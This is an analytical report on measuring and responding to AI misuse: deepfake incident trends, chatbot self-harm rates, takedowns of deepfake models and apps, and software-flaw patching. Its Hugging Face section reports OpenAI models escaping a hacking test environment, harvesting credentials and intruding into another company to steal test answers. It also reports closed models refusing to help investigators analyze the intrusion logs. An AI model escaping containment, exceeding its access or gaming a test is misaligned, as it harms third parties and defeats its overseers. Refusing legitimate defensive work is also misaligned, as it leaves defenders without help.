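GitHub stars are a weak measure of use. Someone who makes deepfakes through an app or a website may never visit GitHub, and many people who star a project never run it. The researchers picked the leading tools as of December 2025, so they may have left out tools that were popular only earlier. The choice of stars as the measure matters most at the end of the series. From February to September 2025 the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier stretch, yet the adjusted risk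 was back near its average because the number of stars had multiplied as well. The study doesn't establish whether the risk really fell or stars grew faster than use.

The label for the period since March 2022 was also a choice. The six-phase rule gives "endemic and mitigated", because the adjusted risk was only moderately high and declined slightly. The researchers instead used "endemic and unmitigated" in the main text, arguing that nobody had shown that any outside measure reduced the risk. A regulator would want the label to show whether controls are working, but this label was based on an assumption about the controls. That assumption also fits poorly with the finding that TikTok's rule had worked.

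That finding is the least convincing. The database gained about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month around August 2020, so the three months before and the three months after would each typically contain about one incident. The same test found that risk rose by 1.77 standard deviations after Facebook launched a contest to build deepfake detectors (p = 0.006). It seems unlikely that a research contest raised risk by almost as much as TikTok's rule lowered it. When the researchers grouped the policies, risk also rose after a set of early measures that included platform bans. In their version with five stretches, risk fell in July 2020, a month before TikTok's update, and they label that stretch "COVID-era suppression". These data don't show that rules at large platforms work better than international declarations, though they may well do so.

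The raw count of reported incidents rose from 0.2 or 0.3 a month before March 2022 to 6.5 a month afterward. Greater attention to such incidents probably doesn't explain all of a rise that large, but how much it explains is unclear. Future rates are also uncertain, since three forecasting methods applied to the same data predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

### Why a one-day reporting delay is not a one-day detection lag

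For deepfake incidents after 2021, the median delay between the incident and the report was one day. This can't be compared directly with the seven days that the 7-1-7 target allows for detecting an outbreak, because the two figures measure different things.

The database needs a date for every incident, but often nobody knows when the misuse began. In their guide, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event if they can find it. Otherwise, editors may fall back on the date of a lawsuit or complaint, then the first public report of harm and, as a last resort, the article's publication date. An incident dated by its first news report has a recorded delay of about zero, however long the real delay was. This version of the guide is newer than the study's data, and the study does not report how many of its dates are fallbacks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

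The hypothetical phishing campaign, which nobody recognized until day 33, shows how large the error can be. If a newspaper reported it on day 34 without saying when it began, the database could date the incident to day 34 and record no delay. If the newspaper also reported when the first emails were sent, the recorded delay would be 29 days, which still leaves out the five days the criminal spent preparing.

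The data end in 2025, so they also leave out incidents discovered after that, such as a 2024 incident that someone uncovers in 2028. This makes the delays for recent incidents look shorter than they will turn out to be. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often had delays of several years, because people discovered them in retrospect. The data also exclude misuse that never becomes news.

The median is still useful for nowcasting. About 98% of the recent incidents in the database arrived within four months, so analysts only have to correct the counts for the latest few months. The figure measures how fast the press and the database's contributors work once a case is public.

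### Comparing harm with exposure

Mengesha and colleagues presented a simpler method at a machine learning conference in 2026. The method omits the search for phases and measures only how harm and exposure changed between two periods. The two studies share three authors.

An analyst begins with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for both periods from the best available sources. Incident databases supply only a minimum for the harm. The directions of the two trends determine the category:

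| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Use falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence can't establish one of the trends, the analyst calls the question unclassifiable. The method requires this, for example, when experts' plausible estimates span more than a factor of 100.

The main example concerns chatbots and self-harm in the United States. Exposure is the number of conversations in which users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and harm is the number of those in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The study estimates that exposure tripled from 4 million conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to 33%, which makes the trend "mitigating"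 even though the number of harmful conversations rose.

To express uncertainty, the analysts assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values within those ranges and classified each draw. The result was 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. The method deliberately moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about a trend's direction, so these percentages are not plain probabilities. With these inputs, harm per conversation declines in more than 80% of the draws.

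The random draws don't test the underlying data, most of which came from OpenAI. The company reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also published how often successive models gave undesired answers in difficult conversations of this kind, and the study used those rates to estimate a drop from about 60% to 8% by late 2025. The study then applied both the share of users and the drop in undesired answers to every major chatbot. So the finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is based largely on OpenAI's assessment of its own models.

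Even so, the incident database would have been a much worse guide. It contained two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, while the estimates were in the millions. OpenAI could publish better figures because the conversations ran through its service. Nobody can produce such figures for a model that runs on users' own computers.

Other examples in the study show where the method works:

| Question | Harm | Exposure | Result |
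|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars in the US, 2024 to 2025 | 537 to 1,021 reported crashes | About 57 million to 187 million miles | Mitigating (91%) |
| AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies | Direction unclear | Number of attempts unknown | Unclassifiable |
| Deepfake investment scams in the US | Probably rising | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |

Crash rates for self-driving cars can be calculated because companies must report crashes to a federal agency and the industry publishes its mileage. Attackers don't publish how often they try, and their failed attempts mostly go unrecorded. Even successful attacks are hard to count. In one widely used dataset, breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in who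 contributed data.

The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, up from 48,000, but only 4,400 mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that about one in 20 victims of consumer fraud complains to a government agency or consumer bureau. Mengesha and colleagues thought that scam attempts had probably grown faster than losses, but considered the evidence too weak to say so in the classification, which is better than assigning a precise phase based on GitHub stars.

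### What incident data can warn of

A single well-documented report can establish that a new kind of harm exists, even without an exposure estimate. Evidence of new harms is probably the most valuable thing a news-based database can offer a monitoring agency, as long as the harm is visible and someone recognizes AI's role in it.

Databases can also reveal a large increase in a familiar harm, such as the surge in deepfakes in 2023, but small increases take a long time to detect. Suppose a database normally gains two incidents of some kind a month, and the misuse then doubles. The first month would bring about four incidents, but about one ordinary month in seven has four or more by chance, so this is weak evidence of an increase. After three months there would be about twelve incidents instead of six, and chance alone would produce twelve or more only about 2% of the time. Detecting the increase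 would therefore take about three months, even if reporting habits stayed the same and every report arrived immediately.

A lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence of safety, especially for rare and catastrophic misuse. If the first recorded case is a mass-casualty attack, there will have been no earlier entry to serve as a warning. Incident counts also cannot show that an open-weight release caused an increase in misuse, because so few entries identify the model. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty in such reports is unavoidable, so better editing would only partly help.

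Better data would have to come from sources other than incident reports. Companies that host open-weight models could publish how much their customers use each one. This would be the nearest equivalent to miles driven in road accident statistics, though it would leave out use on private computers. For harms that are already common, such as sexual deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys. These can find victims whose cases never reached a newspaper, but not those who don't know the images exist.

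## Removing models and images after release

Surveys show that sexual deepfakes are already common. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites one in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Anyone who visits the right websites can see the models, the apps and many of the images. Responders have also had years to act, so sexual deepfakes are a good test of the "respond" half of monitor-and-respond.

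### From base model to victim

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the technologies behind these images. With open-weight models, a company first publishes a base image model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. Someone then trains a LoRA, the small add-on file, on photos of one woman and uploads it to a model-sharing site. Other people download it and generate images of her at home, and some post the results. People who can't run a model themselves can use a "nudify" app or website, which turns an ordinary photo into a fake nude within minutes.

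| Point in the chain | Who can act | What they can remove | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer, model-sharing sites | The official download | Existing copies and everything people have built from them |
| Derivative model | Model-sharing sites | The listing and the uploader's account | Downloaded copies, which anyone can upload again |
| Nudify app or website | App stores, hosting companies, advertisers, payment companies | The app's servers, customers or income | The model behind it, which the operator can offer under a new name |
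| Posted image | Social media, forums, search engines | The post, known copies and links | Saved copies, and new images from the same model |
| Private image or model | Police, if they find the device | The device | Whatever the owner has already shared |

Offenders still prefer open models for making child sexual abuse imagery with AI because the models run offline, where nobody can moderate them. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) attributes this finding to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such imagery online and works to remove it. It is harder to tell how much open-weight models contribute to adult deepfakes, because the operators of nudify apps don't disclose which models they use.

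Closed models can cause the same harm. In late December 2025, users of X prompted Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and girls in photos, and it produced thousands of sexualized images an hour. On January 9, X restricted the chatbot to paying subscribers, but journalists found that free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and app. The company controlled the model, so it could have blocked the feature everywhere.

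### Models on public display

Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 model variants that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded these variants 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. In a closer study of Stable Diffusion and Flux variants on Civitai and Hugging Face, they identified 2,083 that depicted real people, 96% of which depicted women. Some of the people on Civitai were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A person can make such a variant from as few as 20 photos in about 15 minutes, using a home computer with a powerful graphics card.

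These numbers don't show how many of the variants people used for sexual images. Makers had tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude," but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave makers a reason to be discreet. The researchers didn't generate images to check. They also couldn't see private models, so the true number of variants is higher.

The variants were easy to detect because their makers had labeled them. In principle, Civitai could have found each one on the day someone uploaded it. But its rules applied mainly to the images on its pages, so it allowed a model that could produce nudes of a real woman if the sample images were decent. Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it depicted, yet it hosted almost 200 of the deepfake variants. Civitai did not ban models of real people until April 2025, 29 months after the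 first "Celebrity" variant appeared, although anyone could have noticed the problem early in that period.

People downloaded the variants an average of 433 times each in the meantime, so hundreds may still have a given file after the site deletes its listing, though some will have downloaded it twice or deleted it.

A site would have to ban many uploaders, not just the busiest few, to remove most of the variants. One user had uploaded 975 variants, under 3% of the total. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one variant each, and the other 1,407 had shared 96% of the total.

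### What the child abuse figures count

In 2025, the latest year with full figures, the Internet Watch Foundation identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, 2026).

Other measures for the same year show much faster growth. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Reports containing realistic AI material rose from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

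The number of still images, by contrast, seems to have fallen by about a third in 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 for that year. The overall total rose 14% to 8,029, which implies a total of about 7,040 in 2024, nearly all of it still images.

This doesn't mean offenders made fewer images. The IWF cautions that its count of videos depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that many more open-source video models became available in 2025, so some offenders may have switched to video.

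AI material is still a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation handles. Its *Annual Report 2025* counts 311,610 confirmed reports of child sexual abuse material of all kinds, about 630 for every report with realistic AI material. But the AI count misses images that offenders generate offline and keep to themselves, as well as AI images that analysts mistake for photographs.

### What came back after Civitai's ban

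By July 2025, three months after Civitai changed its rules, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of its models of real people to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media reporting cited by Ding and colleagues. That is roughly one in seven, if Civitai's collection of such models was about as large as it had been in December.

Suppose Civitai removed all 34,439 variants and only these 5,000 reappeared. The number of public listings would have fallen by 85%, but the number of private copies would not have fallen. The real fall in public listings was probably smaller, because users may have moved other models to sites that nobody checked.

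Civitai has been stricter about child abuse imagery. Hawkins and colleagues report that it blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for such imagery and removed another five to ten models a month. They found no models on the site designed for photorealistic images of minors. Active enforcement can evidently keep a public site fairly free of such models, but offenders usually share this material in more restricted places.

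### Apps, advertising and payments

Nudify apps are easier to disrupt than model files because they need customers, servers and a way to collect money. An audit cited by Ding and colleagues found that, of 85 nudify websites, 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery and 53 used Google's login. A few companies could therefore disrupt most of the sites by withdrawing these services.

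So far, these companies have mostly acted under pressure. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos. People had downloaded them 705 million times, though not necessarily for that purpose. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage. Forty-seven state attorneys general urged payment companies in 2025 to stop serving sellers of deepfake tools and images.

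Operators can adapt to these measures. When mainstream payment companies withdrew from Civitai, it turned to cryptocurrency. Deciding which apps to remove is also hard. Mai and colleagues cite a test of 155 face-swapping services in which 70% would put a person's face on a nude body. An app store that removed only apps advertised for undressing people would miss many of these.

The audience for nudify services shows little sign of having shrunk. One analysis counted 24 million visitors to 34 of these services in September 2023, and a 2026 report put visitors to such websites at more than 40 million a month. The two counts may cover different sites, so they don't reliably measure growth.

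### Forty-eight hours for a posted image

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a US federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and publishes guidance on it.

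The two-day deadline is shorter than the seven days that the 7-1-7 target allows for an early response, but it starts only when the platform receives the removal request. If someone posts a fake nude on day 0 and the victim finds and reports it on day 20, the platform can leave it up until day 22 and still comply. Finding and reporting the image on day 7 would get it removed 13 days sooner, compared with one day sooner if the deadline were halved.

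Platforms may miss the deadline, so to judge whether the duty works, the commission would need to know how many valid requests they fulfill on time and how often the same image reappears. Enforcement is likely to be hardest against sites that exist to share this material.

Known images are the easiest to keep from being reposted. A platform can compute a hash, a short code that identifies an image, for each new upload and check it against a list of hashes of known images. Some kinds of hash still match after small changes to the image. Once an image is on the list, every platform that uses the list can block it without waiting for another report. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025, most of them not made with AI.

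Hash matching doesn't catch new images, and a model can keep producing them. If a man has a model that generates images of a classmate and posts 50 new ones after the first takedown, their hashes won't be on any list, and someone has to find and report them.

### Whether the total fell

On April 28, 2025, the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. A week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes with more than 650,000 users, shut down after a service provider cut it off. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied whether these events reduced deepfake sharing or moved it elsewhere.

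They followed 4chan and two other sites, which they call A and B, from November 2024 to September 2025. For each category with many deepfakes, they built a comparison from other pornographic categories on the same site, weighted so that their combined activity matched the deepfake category's before the two events. They treated any gap that opened afterward as the effect of the events.

| Site and category | Average weekly gap in posts | Newly active contributors per week |
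|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | +111 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 | +11 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 (not significant) | No reliable estimate |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 (not significant) | No reliable estimate |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Unknown, since users are anonymous |

Users of the 4chan board ask each other for sexual images. In 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts, the poster requested nonconsensual synthetic images of someone. Posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

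The study's claim that the two events caused these increases is less convincing. Activity on site A started to rise in mid-March, before either event and around a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, and the study had too few comparison boards for the 4chan result to reach the usual standard of significance. The comparison categories are also mostly ordinary pornography, so better image generators could have widened the gap even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

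The study is better evidence that public sharing did not collapse. MrDeepfakes had gained an average of about 130 posts a week over seven years, far fewer than the increase on site A alone. Posts on different sites may not be comparable, though. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also found no sign that any of the three sites was removing images. Their data can't show whether the 48-hour duty has helped, because they end before it began.

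The history of MrDeepfakes also suggests that closing one site has a limited effect. MrDeepfakes launched a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018.

Persistent harm is one of the conditions under which monitor-and-respond fails, and it clearly applies here because people keep making these images and no patch protects a woman whose photos are online.

### Whether casual users give up

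Supporters of takedowns can reply that most people who would misuse a model want an easy tool. A determined offender will find a model on a file-sharing site and learn to run it, but a teenager who sees an advertisement for a nudify app may do nothing if the app has been removed. Research on crime prevention supports the general idea that offending can fall when it takes more effort.

The evidence on whether removal reduces deepfakes is indirect. Nudify services attract tens of millions of visitors, many of whom probably couldn't set up a model themselves. Most of Civitai's banned models are not known to have reappeared on another large site. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that studies of bans on other online communities have had mixed results. Some found less activity on the platform that imposed the ban, while others found that users carried on elsewhere.

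Their own study doesn't settle the question because it counts only posts and contributors. Someone who browsed MrDeepfakes or made a single image in an app, and then stopped, would not appear in the data.

Removing apps could reduce the number of offenders much more than the number of images. Suppose 100 people make sexual deepfakes in a month. Twenty run their own models and make 50 images each, while 80 use apps and make two each. If removing the apps makes half of the app users give up, the number of images falls by only 7%, from 1,160 to 1,080, but the number of offenders falls by 40%. If each person who gave up would have targeted a different classmate, 40 classmates would be spared.

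Cutting off convenient access could therefore be worthwhile even if the total number of images barely changes. To test this, researchers would have to survey potential users and victims before and after a large takedown.

### What the law can reach

US federal law covers the distribution of adult deepfakes but not making or keeping them. Most state laws target individuals too. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 laws in 44 states and found only five that explicitly apply to technology companies. In May 2026, Minnesota added another law, which forbids anyone who controls a website or app from letting users nudify people. It exempts services that require substantial technical skill, so it covers the tools that casual users depend on but largely excludes the models themselves.

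In England and Wales, creating an intimate image of an adult without consent is an offense, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to possess a program made to generate child abuse imagery. This law applies to private copies, but police have to find the device first. The possession offense also covers only programs made with that intention, so a general model such as Stable Diffusion remains legal.

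A victim who wants a model removed has fewer options than one who wants an image removed. The 48-hour duty applies to images, and Mai and colleagues note that platforms have no equivalent of image hashing for models that target a particular person.

Existing image laws might apply directly to a model if its weights counted as an image. Guidance in both countries already treats data that someone can convert into an illegal image as the image itself, so offenders can't avoid the law by storing pictures in a zip file. Unlike a zip file, which contains specific pictures, a model's weights hold patterns learned from many. In one study that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers recovered only 109 near copies from 350,000 of the most duplicated training images. A LoRA trained on 20 photos may retain more of them, and researchers have partly reconstructed training pictures of a person from such a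 file. It is unclear whether a court would consider that enough to treat the file as an image.

Export controls are an even less direct tool. Khawam argues that they can reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the Biden administration's January 2025 rule controlled exports of certain closed weights but excluded published ones. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering broader export restrictions that would include open-weight models.

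According to an article in Just Security, export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse. The second objection is especially strong for sexual deepfakes, because the offender and the victim may attend the same school. Export controls also can't withdraw models that are already abroad, and Stable Diffusion has been available worldwide since 2022.

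## Cyberattacks and the race to patch

Responders can stop break-ins through a software flaw with a patch, without finding the attacker or the AI model used, as long as the patch is installed before the attack. They have no equivalent of a patch against sexual deepfakes.

Patching helps only against attacks that exploit software flaws. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers exploited a flaw in 32% of the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident response company, investigated in 2025. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts the share at 7%, so the figure depends heavily on whose cases are counted. The criminal in the hypothetical phishing campaign didn't need a flaw, because an engineer gave him a password.

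### Two clocks

Once someone discovers a flaw, attackers race to exploit it before potential victims install a patch. People who find a flaw often keep it secret at first, so analysts usually time both exploitation and patching from when the flaw gets a public record, called a CVE.

Security companies time exploitation in different ways, and their results are far apart:

| What the clock measures | Sample | Result |
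|---|---|---|
| Publication of the flaw to the earliest evidence of exploitation | 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 | Median 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 |
| Release of the patch to exploitation | Exploited flaws that Google tracked in 2025 | Mean of −7 days, down from −1 in 2024 and 63 in 2018 |
| Time until the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists the flaw as exploited | Flaws on CISA's list | Median 5 days, down from 8.5; mean 28.5, down from 61 |

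The 80-day figure comes from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Kutscher gives the −7 days, which means that attackers were, on average, using a flaw a week before a patch existed. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the figures for earlier years. The CISA figures come from Rapid7. All three measures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so they don't show how long an ordinary flaw goes unexploited.

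The fall in the median from 120 to 80 days does not necessarily mean that attackers are reaching new flaws faster. According to VulnCheck's counts, attackers had exploited 39% of the 2026 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 38% in 2025. The main change was that flaws public for more than a year fell from 36% of the 2025 sample to 30% of the 2026 one, which by itself lowers the median.

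Some attacks come much sooner than these medians. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) describes a flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust software. Greig (2026) reported for The Record that one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups within seven.

The best figures for patching come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, before most of this year's surge in reported flaws. Qualys, a security company, produced the patching figures by analyzing more than a billion records of flaws on CISA's list, collected over four editions of the report. The median time to fix such a flaw completely rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Security Point Break (2026).

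Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) adds that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws. Since most flaws had no completion date, the median of 43 days presumably covers only completed fixes, so the typical delay is longer, just as undetected outbreaks make published detection times too short. CISA's guidance now calls for patching the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

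### What faster patching would gain

VulnCheck's data allow a rough calculation of how often an organization would patch a flaw before attackers exploited it. The calculation assumes that the organization uses all 495 products with flaws on the 2026 list, and that a patch is available on the day each flaw becomes public.

| When the organization installs each patch | Share of the 495 flaws it closes before the first known exploitation |
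|---|---|
| Day of publication | 77% |
| 31 days later | 61% |
| One year later | 30% |

Attackers were already exploiting the other 23% by the day of publication. Patches for those come too late to prevent the first attacks, but patching quickly still protects everyone the attackers haven't reached.

Patching after a month instead of a year would have closed an extra 31% of the flaws in time, while patching on the first day instead of after a month would have closed an extra 15%. The slowest organizations therefore have the most to gain from patching faster. The calculation overstates the risk of slow patching because the first victim is usually another organization. But attackers may also have exploited some flaws before anyone noticed, which would make the risk higher than calculated.

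Organizations also need to detect the break-ins that patches don't prevent. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median time from break-in to detection was 14 days, up from 11 the year before and twice the seven days that the 7-1-7 target allows. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers who had got jobs under false identities.

### More flaws than people can fix

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by November 13. Another tracker had counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. But Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, points out that some of the increase is only a change in record-keeping, because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers.

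Someone has to write a patch for each real flaw. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Few software makers have Microsoft's resources. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a VulnCheck review that counted 217 of these as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. That is about 22 unfixed flaws for every fixed one, although the ledger may not record every fix promptly.

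Some maintainers have stopped accepting reports through their usual programs. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames the backlog for the closure of programs at cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and at the Internet Bug Bounty, which covered open-source software. When such a program closes, maintainers have fewer reports to read but may learn about a serious flaw later.

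Customers then have to install the patches, and they are falling behind too. Organizations in Verizon's data fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025, about 30% more than the year before, but the total number of instances rose 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. The share fixed therefore fell from about 17% to 12%.

### Why the exploited share matters more than the total

Attackers exploit only a small fraction of published flaws. VulnCheck put the share at 1.4% in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. An organization needs to quickly fix only the few flaws that attackers use and that exist in its own systems, not all 100,000. In 2025 the median organization had 16 flaws from CISA's list to patch, up from 11 in 2024, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Most security teams could probably handle 16 urgent patches a year if they knew which ones they were.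 *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) therefore recommends setting priorities by evidence of exploitation, exposure and the damage an attack would do, instead of by severity scores alone.

Even if the share of published flaws that attackers exploit holds steady, the number they exploit can rise. If attackers exploited 1.4% of the 100,222 flaws, that would be about 1,400, a serious increase from the 884 that VulnCheck recorded in all of 2025. If they continued at the pace of the first half of the year, they would have exploited about 870 by mid-November, roughly last year's total, and the share would have fallen below 0.9%. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because changes in who can issue CVE numbers affect only the number published.

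The number of exploited flaws is more informative, but VulnCheck and Google report different trends. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. Google counted 141 flaws that were both published and exploited from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is about two thirds more per month. The two companies use different evidence and count different flaws, so each could be right about the flaws it counts.

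AI-discovered flaws don't seem unusually dangerous so far. VulnCheck identified 1,061 of them and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Many are recent, though, and attackers sometimes take years to exploit a flaw.

To prioritize exploited flaws, defenders need to know quickly which ones they are. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded attacks through 61 newly exploited flaws. CISA had listed only 12 of them, so an organization relying on its list alone would have had no warning about the other 49.

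### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the model-sharing site, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities, with their refusals reduced, when they escaped from the test environment. The incident was not misuse of an open-weight model.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A weekend in July, probably July 11–12 | The agent moves through several of Hugging Face's internal systems and collects credentials |
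| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and removes the agent |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing which model was behind it |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one |
| July 28 | OpenAI reports that it has deactivated the unreleased model, and that its models also accessed four accounts on other services |

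Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to pick out serious signals from routine alerts, flagged the intrusion. By July 16 the company had closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and informed law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). If the intrusion began on July 11, detection and response took five days, well within the 15 days of the 7-1-7 target.

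But the agent had already reached the data it was looking for. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the models took hours to do work that would take a skilled person weeks. A response-time target designed for outbreaks is too slow to prevent theft at that speed, although responding within days can still limit what the attacker does next.

The case also shows how hard it is for a victim to identify the model behind an attack. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and still could not tell whether the attacker was using a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Its chief executive later said the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated (Palmer, 2026, *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*). The suspicion was correct, but a government could hardly restrict a model on that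 basis.

The developer, OpenAI, identified the model that had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had noticed the unusual activity, and the company could compare its records with Hugging Face's. If a criminal had run a downloaded model on his own computers, no developer would have had such records, and Hugging Face might never have learned which model it was.

### When safeguards block the defenders

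Hugging Face first gave the logs to closed models to understand what the agent had done. The models refused to analyze them because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its systems. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

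In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. The incident is strong evidence that an open-weight model can speed up an investigation, but weaker evidence that defenders need open weights, since a closed provider could exempt vetted investigators from its restrictions. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this kind of access after the intrusion, too late for the first days of the response. Giving trusted defenders access early could prevent such a delay, but a small company may not know it needs access until someone attacks it.

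### How AI-run attacks have come to light

There are few clear public cases of attackers running an open-weight model on their own machines. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) mentions Xanthorox AI, a system designed for attacks and for use on private infrastructure, which appeared on darknet forums in early 2025. It became known because its makers offered it to others, but that doesn't show that anyone used it successfully. The hijacking agent that Symantec's decoy caught ran on other people's models, so it exposed itself whenever it looked for a new one.

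In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw in a web administration tool. Google recognized AI's involvement from signs in the code, including an invented severity score (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to The Next Web, Google did not believe that the criminals had used its own Gemini model, but they could have used many others. The response did not depend on identifying the model. Google told the software's maker about the flaw, and the maker released a patch before the criminals could carry out the mass attack they had planned.

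In November Google described exploit_agent, an AI system that Russian-speaking hackers had used to look for newly patched flaws and attack organizations that had not yet installed the patches. The system did this with no person involved, and Otto (2026) calls it the first fully automated attack of its kind in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Google found the system on a server that the attackers had left exposed, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*. The attacks also left conspicuous traces because the system favored speed over stealth.

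Both of Google's discoveries depended partly on careless attackers. An attacker who cleaned up the code and secured the server would be much harder to find, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence of how often attackers use downloaded models. By contrast, Anthropic could see how a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Anthropic's coding tool in 2025, because the tool ran on the company's own service. Even so, the group had used it against about 30 organizations.

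These cases are also recent. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and system failures. Attackers can find unpatched servers with old tools, for example, so they don't always need a new model.

### What Scale AI's test measured

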